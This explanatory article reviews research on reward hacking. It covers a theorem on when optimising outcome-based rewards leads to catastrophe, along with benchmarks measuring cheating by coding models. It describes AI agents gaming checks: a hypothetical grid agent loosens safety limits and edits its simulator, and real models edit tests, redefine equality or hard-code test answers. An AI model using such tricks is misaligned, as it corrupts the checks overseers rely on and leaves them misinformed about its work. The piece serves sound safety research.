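A more capable model can find ways to score well that a weaker model would miss. The danger is greatest when the reward depends only on outcomes, so any two methods with the same result earn the same score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls such a reward consequentialist. A deontological reward instead scores the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a person would do.

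A developer who scores outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the model then chooses the method. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which a perfectly capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising almost any fixed reward of this kind.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In the paper's model, the agent knows how its environment will respond to each action and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The researchers compare the true value of the result with two baselines.

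The contemporary value is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and stay on the floor, which is useless but harmless.

The primordial value is the best average result of a perfectly capable agent that maximises a reward chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers assume this outcome is far worse than a robot lying on the floor. They call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

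Their main example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for keeping the software able to pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This increases its reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A developer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

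### How much information would a safe reward need?

The theorem concerns how many bits of information the proxy contains about the designer's true preferences. A 1,000-bit message from the designer can convey at most 1,000 bits of this information. One choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a million human comparisons supply at most a million bits, however large the network trained on them.

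If the average true value is at least the threshold T, the theorem requires

information ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ B)

p is the chance that a fully capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, for the outcome where this average is highest. B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability B.

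The theorem has three main conditions:

- Each outcome's true value comes independently from the same distribution, so knowing one value reveals nothing about another.
- The true values are independent of what the agent is able to bring about.
- The designer fixes the proxy without any information about the environment beyond what the true preferences reveal.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent will typically pass about a million outcomes first. Most of those outcomes therefore have to be good, and the designer has to supply information about each one separately.

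In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either good or bad, and B is the share that are good. Suppose one in 1,000 is good and the designer wants a good result at least half the time. That takes about 4 bits for each place on the list, or 4 billion bits in total if each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible.

The researchers suggest a far larger figure for the coding agent. They estimate that one complete history of prompts, data and logs might take terabytes to describe, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. But the theorem counts the bits needed to identify a good outcome, which depends on how rare good outcomes are. If one history in 1,000 were good, 10 bits would identify one, however long its full description. The requirement would reach terabytes only if good outcomes were astronomically rare.

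### Do short rules fail sooner?

The theorem applies to short programs, learned reward models and written constitutions, if they score outcomes and stay fixed. It therefore gives no general reason to prefer an elaborate reward to a simple one.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest possible share of good results for a given amount of information. The table shows this share for a 500-character program, which contains at most 4,000 bits, and for a million human comparisons. As before, one outcome in 1,000 is good.

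| Chance that a given outcome is possible | Good results with the program, at most | Good results with the comparisons, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.4% | 17% |
| One in a billion | 0.11% | 0.24% |

The short rule has a lower limit in every row, but in the last row both rewards are almost useless. These are only upper limits. For example, a million comparisons of writing style would provide little information about how to run a power grid. A short rubric can also provide more information than its length suggests, because a language-model judge has already learned a lot about human preferences from its training data.

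Experiments don't show that elaborate rewards reliably resist gaming for longer than simple ones. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight learned reward models on pairs of genuine and deceptive answers. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most kinds of deception than models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. When the reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusal, a larger model classified 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's answers as exploiting it. Comparing answers with a reference cut this rate to 25.5 per cent. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the rate to 27.7 per cent overall, and from 30.6 to 36.7 per cent on ambiguous questions. In a separate task with charts, using a language model to check the evidence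 by meaning rather than by keyword reduced exploitation.

A short rule can also be safe if good outcomes have something simple in common. The chess reward from the first section, for example, remains adequate for a superhuman program that can only move pieces. The theorem's independence condition doesn't hold in chess, because you can infer the value of every other win from one example.

The researchers extend the theorem to clusters of equally valuable outcomes, where p is the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that p would stay tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems doubtful for broad clusters, such as every future in which the grid keeps working. If the agent could reach each cluster half the time and one cluster in 1,000 were good, the theorem would require only 8 bits.

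### How much optimisation is too much?

The paper also proves a positive result called Goldilocks' Law. It applies when a KL penalty limits how far the agent moves from the best uninformed policies, and those policies sometimes differ in true value. Some proxy and some strength of optimisation will then beat the contemporary value, however few bits the designer supplies. The proof uses a proxy made of a little true reward and a lot of random noise. Weak optimisation of this proxy helps on average because the noise cancels out.

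An invented example shows how more optimisation can first help and then harm. Suppose an agent's behaviour is ordinary 90 per cent of the time, worth 0.5, and better almost all the rest of the time, worth 0.8. One time in a million it does something disastrous, worth −1. The proxy scores the ordinary and better behaviour correctly but gives the disaster a 1. The strength of optimisation is 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

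| Strength of optimisation | How often the disaster happens | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.79 |
| 40 | 2.9% | 0.75 |
| 60 | 62% | −0.31 |

A developer can't use the theorem to determine where to stop, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny. Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards showed the same general pattern, with the true score rising before it fell.

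Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different theory in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider a proxy that is wrong about only a few states of the world. In their example, a railway junction has four settings. Three are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth causes a crash and is worth 0. If the proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1, a strong optimiser will crash the trains. An auditor could find this error by reading four numbers, but a junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings.

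If people consider no state perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can provably be catastrophic. If they consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about more states. The proofs show that such proxies exist, but not that developers are likely to produce one.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. If the agent in the table picked from the top tenth of its original behaviour, the chance of disaster would rise at most tenfold, to one in 100,000, and the average true value would be about 0.8.

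### Does the theorem describe real systems?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) distinguishes the claim that virtually any goal is fatal when pursued to the extreme from an estimate of how much optimisation it takes to do harm. The catastrophe theorem covers only perfect optimisation, which no existing model achieves, so a developer can't use it to determine whether next year's model will be too capable for a given reward.

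The paper also notes that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and that the frozen model does not explicitly maximise a reward when people use it. It may still behave as if it did, but the theorem does not prove this.

The gap between the baselines is another assumption. In the paper's simplest case, it exists because the researchers assign safe results to a larger share of policies than of outcomes. In real environments, it depends on what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy used this way of defining catastrophe in an early version of their work on the theorem, but in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) they call it "problematic" because of that dependence.

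The new definition of catastrophe compares an agent's performance with the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent and the value of a history unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, the first might be the value of a city that people keep improving, and the second the value of a world of randomly chosen blocks. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it falls at least halfway from the first value to the second. This makes the size of a loss easier to interpret, but it does not establish that capable agents will cause one.

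### Does exploitation grow with capability?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capabilities, mainly by changing network size. Greater capability lowered the true reward in five cases, and in four of them the agent's strategy changed suddenly.

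One traffic simulation rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. Smaller models let cars merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped the merging cars so that the more numerous cars already on the highway never had to slow down. A developer who had tested only small models would have had little warning. Greater capability did not always do harm, though. In an Atari game, larger agents rewarded for surviving with few shots also earned more points.

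Results for language models are also mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in one coding environment. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rarely cheated, and cheating became common only in models that had also learned how the evaluator worked. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, exploitation of the form-only reward instead fell from 42.6 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent at 32 billion, but 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. In the earlier rubric experiments, larger models still exploited a weak judge.

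*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

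On solvable problems, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend in cheating over time, and cheating fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks, and an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* reports a rate of only 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that training matters as well as capability, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

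These results can both be true because a more capable model can solve more tasks without cheating. Suppose an older model can't honestly solve 40 per cent of its tasks and cheats on a tenth of those, while a newer one can't honestly solve 10 per cent and cheats on three-tenths of those. The overall cheating rate falls from 4 to 3 per cent, although the newer model is three times as likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that cheating increased with difficulty for most models, and Gabor and colleagues warn that cheating may just have moved to harder tasks.

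Developers also give better models longer tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 large programs, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but every model had a gap. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler. The gap also includes honest mistakes, such as programs whose parts do not work together.

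### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The theorem does not cover rewards that score actions directly. For example, the grid agent could lose reward whenever it changed a safety limit or the simulator without an engineer's approval, no matter how few outages followed. This rule is short, and an auditor could check it against a log of changes. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because it could then hide a violation and keep its reward.

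However, if people reward only actions they already know to be good, they lose much of the benefit of scoring outcomes, because the model could no longer find a cure by a method nobody would have thought to approve. A developer can instead reward the result and forbid certain actions, but a capable model may find a permitted action that has the same effect as a forbidden one.

Zhong and colleagues told models not to modify the tests, but some edited them anyway. Others redefined what it means for two values to be equal, or wrote functions that counted how often the tests had called them and changed their answers accordingly. Making the tests read-only blocked the edits but not the other tricks. Telling models to stop and report contradictory tests worked better on short problems. The strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on those problems from 92 to 1 per cent, but o3 still cheated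 33 per cent of the time. On the larger software tasks, letting the model hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. These experiments changed the instructions and the tools, not the training reward, so they don't show what a model would learn from a penalty for the same actions.

The developer can also keep updating the reward, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests. The agent could learn from feedback on its behaviour, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and look for evidence of people's preferences in its surroundings. The designer would then have to judge only the options that come up, instead of ranking a huge list in advance. If the grid agent asked before loosening a safety limit, an engineer could refuse without having foreseen the request. This safeguard would work only if the agent asked before it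 acted and the engineer understood what the change would do. The paper does not prove when such updates would prevent a catastrophe.
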